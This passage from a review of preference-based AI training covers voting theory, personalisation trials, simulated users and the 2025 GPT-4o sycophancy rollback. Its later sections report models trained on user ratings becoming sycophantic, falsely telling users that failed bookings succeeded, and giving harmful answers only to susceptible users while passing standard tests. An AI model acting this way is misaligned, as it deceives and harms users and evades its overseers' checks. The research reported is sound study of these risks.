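Each rule produces a different winner from the same votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet three conditions at once unless one person's preferences decide the ranking regardless of everyone else's. It would have to always give a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people compare those two. The packing lists example fails the third condition because the order of A and B depends on C.

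Developers can still avoid particular faults. Conitzer and colleagues are especially concerned about near-copies, because language models often write several versions of the same answer and the Borda count is very sensitive to them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of closeness. Lists of 39 and 40 items are near-copies by most standards, but one user might consider a friendly and a curt version of the same list copies while another finds them quite different.

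The bigger practical obstacle is getting the right data. Conitzer and colleagues' first proposal requires several people to judge the same answers, but in a conversation log usually only one person has seen each answer. Their second proposal depends on a model's predictions about people who were never asked.

### Unanimity and majority tests

Another approach is to state axioms, the conditions that any acceptable rule must meet, and check training methods against them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses two. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule produces that ranking. For the packing lists, that ranking is A, B, C. Bradley–Terry training produces a different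 one, so it fails the second axiom.

Training passes the first test as long as each answer can be given any score. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied linear reward models, which add up an answer's features with a fixed weight on each, and proved that training them can fail both tests.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this can happen with two features and two groups. The larger group values an answer by the sum of both features. The smaller group cares only about the first feature and wants less of it. The groups disagree on most comparisons, and the reward model that best fits those gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. If one answer has 0.01 less of the first feature than another and 0.02 more of the second, both groups value it 0.01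 more, but the reward model scores it 0.01 lower.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent the unanimity failure, which Hollender and Kraiczy proved can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They recovered the unanimity guarantee for linear models by assuming that the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Answers written by language models are unlikely to meet this assumption because they tend to be similar.

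Ge and colleagues instead propose ranking answers by how many others each one beats in majority votes, as far as a linear model can produce that ranking. Their rule never reverses a unanimous preference. For the packing lists, it would put A first. They stress that the work is theoretical, and using the rule requires knowing which answer the majority prefers in each pair. A more recent algorithm, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), works with incomplete preferences and breaks the two axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training does.

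The importance of the unanimity result depends on who counts as a voter. Thousands of users will rarely all agree, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat the principles of a constitution as the voters. For example, an answer that is both more helpful and less harmful than another could then get the lower score, which would be a serious fault in a model trained on a written specification.

### Protecting the worst-off group

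Chakraborty and colleagues object to using any single reward model, because they proved that it falls short of a model trained for one group alone by at least a certain amount. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. They call this an impossibility result, though it shows only that a single model can't serve every group as well as separate models would.

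Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts the preference data into groups and trains a reward model for each. It then looks for the assistant that does best by the group it serves worst:

best assistant = the π that maximises (lowest group's average reward) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Suppose each user in the first example gets a value of 1 from the list they prefer and 0 from the other. Ignoring drift, the max-min assistant writes each list half the time, so both groups average 0.5. Always writing S would give an overall average of 0.7. The max-min method therefore raises the minority's average from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the overall average from 0.7 to 0.5.

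Group size doesn't affect this result. If only 1% of users preferred R, the assistant would still write R half the time, and the overall average would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. Few people would accept that for packing lists, but people might accept it if R were a warning that protects a small group from serious harm.

To compare groups, the developer also has to put their rewards on a common scale, and people's choices between answers don't provide one. In a Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of the predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off.

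### Why comparisons hide how much people care

To make people as satisfied as possible on average, a developer needs to know how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant for US college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of answers makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value.

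Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user chooses between answers by their own Bradley–Terry rule. A number k, the same for everyone, determines how reliably users choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained assistant delivers. With a distortion of 2, users could get, on average, half the value that was achievable.

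A small example shows where the loss comes from. Take k = 5, and suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and any other at 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, but the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Overall, every comparison splits about 50:50, so nobody can tell from the comparisons which answer is special, even though its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

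If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − e⁻ᵏ). Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. This method has no reward model and searches for an assistant whose answers would, on average, win at least half of comparisons against any rival's.

| k | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Proven ceiling for RLHF and DPO with no limit on drift |
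|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the assistant must stay close to its starting model, the guarantee for Nash learning still holds, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues' example of this growth requires most comparisons to involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. This could happen when a developer trains one model on comparisons between another model's answers. They leave open whether the distortion can be that large when the compared answers come from the starting model itself.

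These worst cases don't show how much value a typical assistant loses. Nash learning also doesn't help the minority in the first example. With no limit on drift, it would write S every time, because S wins 70% of comparisons against R. Among the three packing lists, it would choose A, since A wins a majority against each of the others. It mixes answers only when majority preferences form a circle. They do for the 23 voters, where it would give X 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%.

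Better data could help more than a better rule for combining expectations. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons from each person instead of one can be enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. A developer could then maximise the average, protect the worst-off or aim for something in between. But this requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, and not every log records that.

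### Giving different groups different answers

The limits above apply to an assistant that treats everyone alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers one that knows which groups a user belongs to. In a simple case, there are two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers, and each user gets a value of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average value of 0.5, while an assistant that knows the user's type can achieve 1.

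Users usually belong to several groups at once, such as parents, beginners and people on phones, and training a separate model for each combination would leave most combinations with too little data. Given enough data, Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm trains one model that matches Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person, the algorithm's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

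The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which one each user belongs to. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the guarantee is no better than before. For instance, knowing users' nationality would help little in choosing the length of answers if people in the same country disagree about length as much as they do about values. The coffee test also provides little evidence about assistants, and the only other experiment used ratings that a language model generated for six answers to one question. The next section describes trials with real users, which provide better evidence of what personalised training achieves.

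### Three ways to reflect disagreement

All the methods so far try to find the best answer or mixture of answers for a population or group. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three other aims:

| Aim | What the assistant does | With the two packing lists | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the full range of reasonable answers | Offers a short list and a roomy one | Which answers people consider reasonable |
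| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a particular view or style when asked | Writes whichever list the user has chosen | Whether the result is faithful to that choice |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as the population would | Writes S in 70% of conversations and R in 30% | How common each preference is |

The last column follows *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which emphasises that success at one aim is not evidence of success at another.

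Overton pluralism suits questions on which a user may want to hear several views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this range is hard to define, and that a badly drawn one can lead a model to give a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. Covering several views also makes answers longer, so offering two packing lists would annoy people who wanted one short list. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to cover several views in one answer.

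Distributional pluralism is useful for predicting how a population would answer a survey, or for keeping a writing assistant from giving everyone the same plot, but it serves individual users poorly. If 70% of users prefer S and the assistant picks S 70% of the time without knowing who is asking, the chance that a user gets their preferred list is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Always writing S would satisfy 70% of users.

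Steerable pluralism is the closest to adjustable behaviour. A change in the output is not enough to show that steering works, because a model told that a user is religious might add a blessing and otherwise give the same advice. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, also found a case where models were similarly accurate although some followed the organisation's own way of deciding much less closely than others. Such models could behave differently in situations the test did not cover.

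### Which disagreements a setting can resolve

Conitzer and colleagues compare the choice to a group deciding where to have dinner. If people disagree strongly, they can split up and go to different restaurants. An assistant can likewise vary its packing lists, tone, formatting and amount of explanation by user. One user's fifteen-item list doesn't prevent another user from getting a forty-item list, so the developer doesn't need a voting rule as long as each person can get the list they want.

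A setting can't resolve a disagreement about what the assistant may do to other people. If one user wants help writing political messages aimed at particular voters, those voters are affected whatever settings they have chosen themselves. The same is true of tenants when a landlord uses an assistant to screen them. Conitzer and colleagues add the case of a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and warn that separate systems built for different groups may conflict with one another.

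Safety limits, on which the PRISM participants disagreed, are similar. A switch would satisfy someone who only wants to avoid upsetting content, but not someone who wants the assistant to refuse to help anybody build a weapon, because that wish concerns what other users can do. The developer has to decide such questions for everyone, though the methods above can inform the decision.

Some preferences are risky to grant without limit even though they affect only the user. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce what they already believe. The Model Spec's firm default of objectivity partly guards against this.

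Even for packing lists, someone has to choose what the assistant does before it has any information about the user. Suppose 70% of people prefer S and the rest prefer R, and one in five of those who dislike the default change it. With S as the default, 76% of people end up with the list they prefer. With R as the default, 44% do. The developer could ask every new user which they want, but would still need a default for those who skip the question.

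## Trials of models adjusted to individuals and groups

Few studies have let people try an assistant trained on their own preferences, because researchers must collect those preferences, train a model and then find the same people again. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X. The 530 returning PRISM participants, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which.

### Four models side by side

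| Model | Training | Information about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it | None |
| Pooled | DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences together | None |
| Personalised | DPO on the same preferences | A learned code for each user |
| Prompted | Llama as Meta released it | A written description in the prompt |

Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted model at random. Two versions used the 8-billion-parameter Llama and two used the 70-billion-parameter one. At each size, one version had only the participant's demographic details, such as age and education. The other also had the participant's 2023 statement and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM conversations and choices.

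Each participant did four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from all four models and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100. The models had new labels in every round, so participants couldn't carry over an impression from one round to the next.

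### A learned code for each user

A language model turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers before it processes them. The personalised model gets ten extra lists in front of the prompt, called soft tokens, which don't stand for any words. Training adjusts the soft tokens and the model together so that the soft tokens help the model produce the answers this user preferred.

PRISM has only about 45 rated answers per person, probably too few to learn ten separate tokens for each person. The method therefore learns ten sets of tokens shared by all users, and for each user it learns only the ten weights that mix those sets into the user's code.

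The training formula applies the DPO loss twice to each preference pair:

loss = α · L(u) + (1 − α) · L(u₀)

Here L(u) is the DPO loss from the first section when the model in training receives the user's own code, u. L(u₀) is the same loss with a generic code, u₀, which the model uses for anyone it has no data on. The reference model never receives a code. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. Suppose one user prefers a short packing list and most others prefer a long one. Training on that user's choice makes short lists more likely under both codes. Other users' choices outweigh this effect under the generic code but counteract it much less under the user's own code, so the model can learn to write a short list for this user and a long one for a new user.

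The code takes up ten tokens, while the written descriptions averaged between 175 and 581. But a user can't read or correct the code the way they could a persona summary.

### Small gains from knowing the individual

| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
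| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The prices are what participants said they would pay for a subscription, though nobody could buy one. Participants clearly preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one on all three measures. The advantage also held for emotional wellbeing, which was not a subject in the training data.

The personalised model's lead over the pooled one is much less certain. Its lead in first choices fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Based on how people ranked the models after talking with them, the personalised model would win only about 51% of direct comparisons.

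Its lead in the ratings was only 1.46 points out of 100, and the size of that lead depends on how the analysis treats technical errors. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most errors. An error in the first answer lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues got the 1.46 figure by adjusting statistically for these errors. When they instead removed the affected conversations, rounds or participants, the lead fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points.

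Training on a varied group of people therefore produced most of the benefit, and knowing which of them was asking added very little. A developer could get most of the same benefit by improving the model's default behaviour.

This doesn't rule out larger gains from personalised training elsewhere. The model was small, its training data came from 2023, and participants sent each model only about three messages per round. The new trial also kept PRISM's limit of about 50 words per answer, which left little room to vary length, one of the easiest things to adjust for each user. A forty-item packing list, for example, would hardly fit.

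Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gap may also be small because people raised the same subjects as two years earlier. If they did, the pooled model could have learned to predict from the question alone what kind of answer would suit them. For example, if most questions about travelling with a baby come from people who want brief answers, a pooled model can learn to answer those questions briefly without knowing who is asking.

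The prompted model's poor result is more surprising, since products usually personalise by adding information to the prompt. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small open models and hadn't optimised the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. Size alone didn't help, though, as participants rated the 70-billion-parameter versions about six points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones. Persona summaries did help in Jin and colleagues' experiments, but their model had been trained with such summaries, and an LLM judge scored the main test.

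Participants also rated how likely each model was to know their preferences. The pooled model scored 5.5 points above the generic model, although it had no information about them. The prompted model had a description of them but scored 3.9 points below the generic model. Users' belief that an assistant knows their preferences is therefore weak evidence that it has information about them.

### Longer and more flattering answers

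First answers averaged about 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a first choice by 1.57.

Adjusting for length almost eliminated the pooled model's advantage over the generic one in first choices, reducing its odds ratio from 1.31 to 1.02 (1 means no difference). The personalised model's odds ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.14. Kirk and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the user codes capture something beyond length, but the evidence is thin because the margin of error for 1.14 extends down to 1.00. In the rankings after the full conversation, both fine-tuned models had an adjusted odds ratio of 1.19. Length may also be part of what people wanted, since a slightly longer answer can contain more useful information when the limit is 50 words.

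GPT-5.4 then graded the conversations from 1 to 10 on each of several traits. One was relationship-seeking, or acting as a companion, for instance by claiming shared experiences. The table compares the two fine-tuned models with the other two.

| Feature | Increase in fine-tuned models | Rating points per unit | Increase × points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
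| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

On average, people rated the fine-tuned models 6.9 points higher than the other two. By this rough calculation, sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for about a quarter of that difference. The calculation assumes that each feature caused the higher ratings that went with it, which the trial can't establish because it didn't vary the features one at a time.

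The personalised model scored highest of the four on both traits, though its averages were only 3.1 and 3.6 out of 10. The larger concern is that repeating the process could make a model still more flattering, because training on ratings made the models more flattering and people then rated flattering answers higher. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of sycophancy, as the next section describes. A two-minute conversation can't show whether people would still want such an assistant after months of use.

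### Behaviour as a guide to preference

PRISM-X also recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These signals identified the same best model as people's explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for two random picks from four models.

Explicit judgments weren't perfectly consistent either. Participants gave their highest rating and first rank to the same model in 69% of rounds, so no behavioural signal could have matched both measures every time, but the behavioural signals still fell far short of that level.

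A developer who had only these signals would have missed much of the result. Participants wrote slightly more to the personalised model than to the generic one, about 13 characters on top of 181. They did not write significantly more to the pooled model, although they clearly preferred it.

This is a reason not to treat message counts or time spent as a measure of satisfaction. It applies less to methods that read what users write, because a message such as "shorter" states what the user wants. The trial's setting was also unusual. Participants had four chat windows open and were told to talk to each model enough to form an opinion, which probably evened out how much they wrote, whereas users of an ordinary product can leave when they dislike an answer.

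### Asking people or inferring what they want

The participants' stated expectations were more stable. 92% still endorsed what they had written in 2023, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree makes a yes more likely, and 47% made at least some changes when invited to edit the text. When Kirk and colleagues sorted the statements by subject, only requests for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

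The participants' preference for being asked over having their wishes inferred, also mentioned earlier, depends on what counts as inference. These are the scores out of 100 for each method:

| Source of information | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 50 |
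| Facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 36 |

The camera's low score reduces the average for inference. Chat history, the source closest to conversation logs, scored only about ten points below the two methods that ask the user. Participants rated chat history 71 for usefulness but 58 for leaving them in control.

### Language models in place of users

Recruiting the same people twice is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details, 2023 statement and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

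The simulated users came close to the overall result. Those that held their own conversations put the four models in the same order as people did, while those that read the real ones swapped the top two. Simulating individuals worked much less well:

| | Picks the participant's favourite |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 40% |
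| The participant's own ratings | 69% |

The order in which GPT-4o received the conversations had a large effect on its rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, but in a study that didn't, this bias could easily determine which model won.

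The conversations differed too. Simulated users favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or very recent news. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing.

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, but newer models have similar problems. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users who wanted help with coding or writing. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then compared how common each group was among real and simulated users, using a score that is 0 when the two populations behave identically.

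Two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing, and the best writing score came from a model trained on WildChat itself. Every simulator missed some common behaviours and produced others that real users didn't show. Larger models weren't reliably better, but combining two simulators with different weaknesses matched real users more closely.

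Simulators can also respond to different cues than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its pushback depended more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another model, so it often disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold.

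Another GPT model and two Claude models responded to challenges more like real users, but all three pushed back far too often. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies made its overall rate of pushback more realistic but did not make it more sensitive to challenges. Language models did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Huang concludes that researchers need to check each simulator separately.

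Such a check requires real people to compare with, so simulated users can't replace groups missing from the data. If a log contains almost nobody over 65, a developer could have a model simulate a thousand older users and get a precise figure for how many want short answers, but couldn't check that figure against the log. The simulated users would also probably agree with one another more than real older people do. Interviewing enough older people to check the figure would also supply much of the missing information.

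### Models for whole countries

Training for a country requires less data from each person than training for an individual. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained separate reward models on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Their method compares each country's preferences with the scores of a general reward model. It keeps mainly the pairs on which the two disagree, then gives each pair a weight:

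weight = min( 1, exp( [r₀(y⁺) − r₀(y⁻)] / β ) )

Here r₀ is the general model's score, y⁺ is the answer the participant preferred and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher, and 0.05 if the gap is three points. The weighting assumes that a small disagreement probably reflects a real cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. This is debatable, because the largest disagreements could also be where a country's values are most distinctive.

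The table shows how often the reward models predicted the choices of people left out of training, averaged over the seven countries. OpenAssistant is a small reward model, and Tülu 3 is a larger one.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Disagreements only, unweighted | 46.9% | 39.1% |
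| All pairs, weighted | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7% | 61.4% |

The full method, in the last row, beat ordinary training by less than a point on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one. Adjusting its settings raised the scores to 63.4% on the smaller model and 61.8% on the larger one. Mexico had the largest gain with the smaller model, from 60.9% to 67.7%, but its score fell to 63.4% with the adjusted settings. Oh and colleagues held back 15% of each country's participants for testing, only about seven to 14 people per country, so differences of this size could easily depend on who those people were.

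Training only on unweighted disagreements did worse than guessing. People in these countries share many preferences with everyone else, and a model trained only on the exceptions learns to get the shared preferences wrong.

In a second test, the team compared the reward models' scores with national opinion surveys. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, but the test covered only four countries, chosen because the method had already done well there on PRISM. One of them, Australia, showed no gain.

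Agarwal and colleagues adapted the assistant itself. Their training moved its answers closer to the cultural profiles of five countries but lost most of the differences between those countries. For India, training on data based on real survey answers reduced the distance from the national profile by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same amount of data that a language model had written from invented personas.

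The improvement also varied by subject. Averaged over the five countries, the models moved closer to the profiles on subjects such as hierarchy, competition and planning. They moved further away on humane orientation, which covers generosity and kindness, and hardly changed on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have limited the change on gender equality. Matching some countries more closely could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. The training data include arguments for that view wherever a survey respondent held it.

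Representing a country can turn into stereotyping its people. If a woman asks whether to take a job that her husband opposes, a model adapted to her country's average might advise her to turn it down, even if she and millions of others there disagree with that average. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide minorities within a country. Their data were also entirely in English, so the Chilean and Mexican preferences came from people who could take part in an English-language study.

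Stereotyping can be hard to detect in individual answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate PRISM-X conversations for stereotypes about the user, and it gave almost all of the conversations the lowest possible score. But an answer of 50 words can seem reasonable on its own even if the model consistently advises women to be more cautious than men. To find such a pattern, researchers would have to ask the same question on behalf of different people and compare the answers.

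## What happened when products learned from their users

In the PRISM-X trial, training on people's ratings made small models slightly more flattering. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released a flattering model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains each update. After supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

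The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.25. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.35, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.15, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more likely. A developer who tested the changes separately would not see the problem.

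OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the old one. The release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who try each model before launch said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, because the users who tried it had liked it.

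The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

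### What OpenAI changed and what its account can prove

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today but be dissatisfied with the answer a year later. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

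The company also concluded that a single default can't suit everyone, and promised users a choice of personalities. This helps people who find ChatGPT too chatty or too cold. It does less to reduce sycophancy, because the people most drawn to flattery could choose the most flattering personality. A more relevant measure is the Model Spec's rule that tone may adapt to the user but objectivity may not.

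OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company decided, since it had little reason to falsely admit overriding its own testers' doubts. It is much weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once. It published no sycophancy scores and no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs feedback. It is also unclear how new the use of that feedback was. In the first post, OpenAI describes it as a normal part of training, while in the second it describes an additional reward introduced with this update. The incident shows that a model can do well in an A/B test and still be too sycophantic to keep, but how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs feedback is unknown.

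### An earlier warning from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this risk in a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad and so needs no preference pairs. After each round, the updated model talked to more simulated users, whose ratings became the data for the next round. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training.

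In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In those experiments, every user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then tested a therapy-like setting in which only some users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged something harmful they wanted to do. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful answers mainly to them, while treating the rest appropriately. Nobody had designed the training to single them out, but the model earned the highest reward by giving each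 kind of user the answers they rated best, which is also how personalised training works.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the test questions didn't include the kind of background that set off the harmful answers. Checking real conversations would help only if the sample were large enough. A random sample of 100 users would include two susceptible people on average, but would have a 13% chance of including none. The harmful model might even win an A/B test, since its average rating would be higher.

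Two remedies worked only partly. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data. Even at 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful-looking conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

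Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the signs of susceptibility into the users' backgrounds. Real users may give weaker clues, although a persona summary could supply some. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people rate answers this way. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are now old and small.

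Later work supports parts of this account. In PRISM-X, real people rated flattery more highly. In Kongsilp's study, simulated customers thanked an agent for failures they couldn't see, like the users with the failed booking. Neither study tested whether a model would single out susceptible people. The GPT-4o update doesn't settle that either, because OpenAI described a change in the model's general behaviour.

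### Code editors that update within hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions much more often than OpenAI's release schedule would allow. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a very large record of which suggestions people accept.

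Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the programmer accepts is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

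Cursor uses this reward in a reinforcement learning method that is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update it has to release the new version and collect new reactions. One cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Training on fresh reactions avoids a problem with public logs such as WildChat, in which users were reacting to models that are now years out of date.

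The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions, which the reward was meant to achieve.

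In March 2026, the company described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, updates the model, runs automated tests and releases the new version if there is no significant drop in quality. The whole cycle takes about five hours. These are the changes the team measured in A/B tests:

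| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two measures improved only slightly. It is hard to judge how much these changes matter without the starting rates, the number of users or a margin of error. Some of the drop in dissatisfaction could also come from the shorter wait.

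### How Composer gamed its reward

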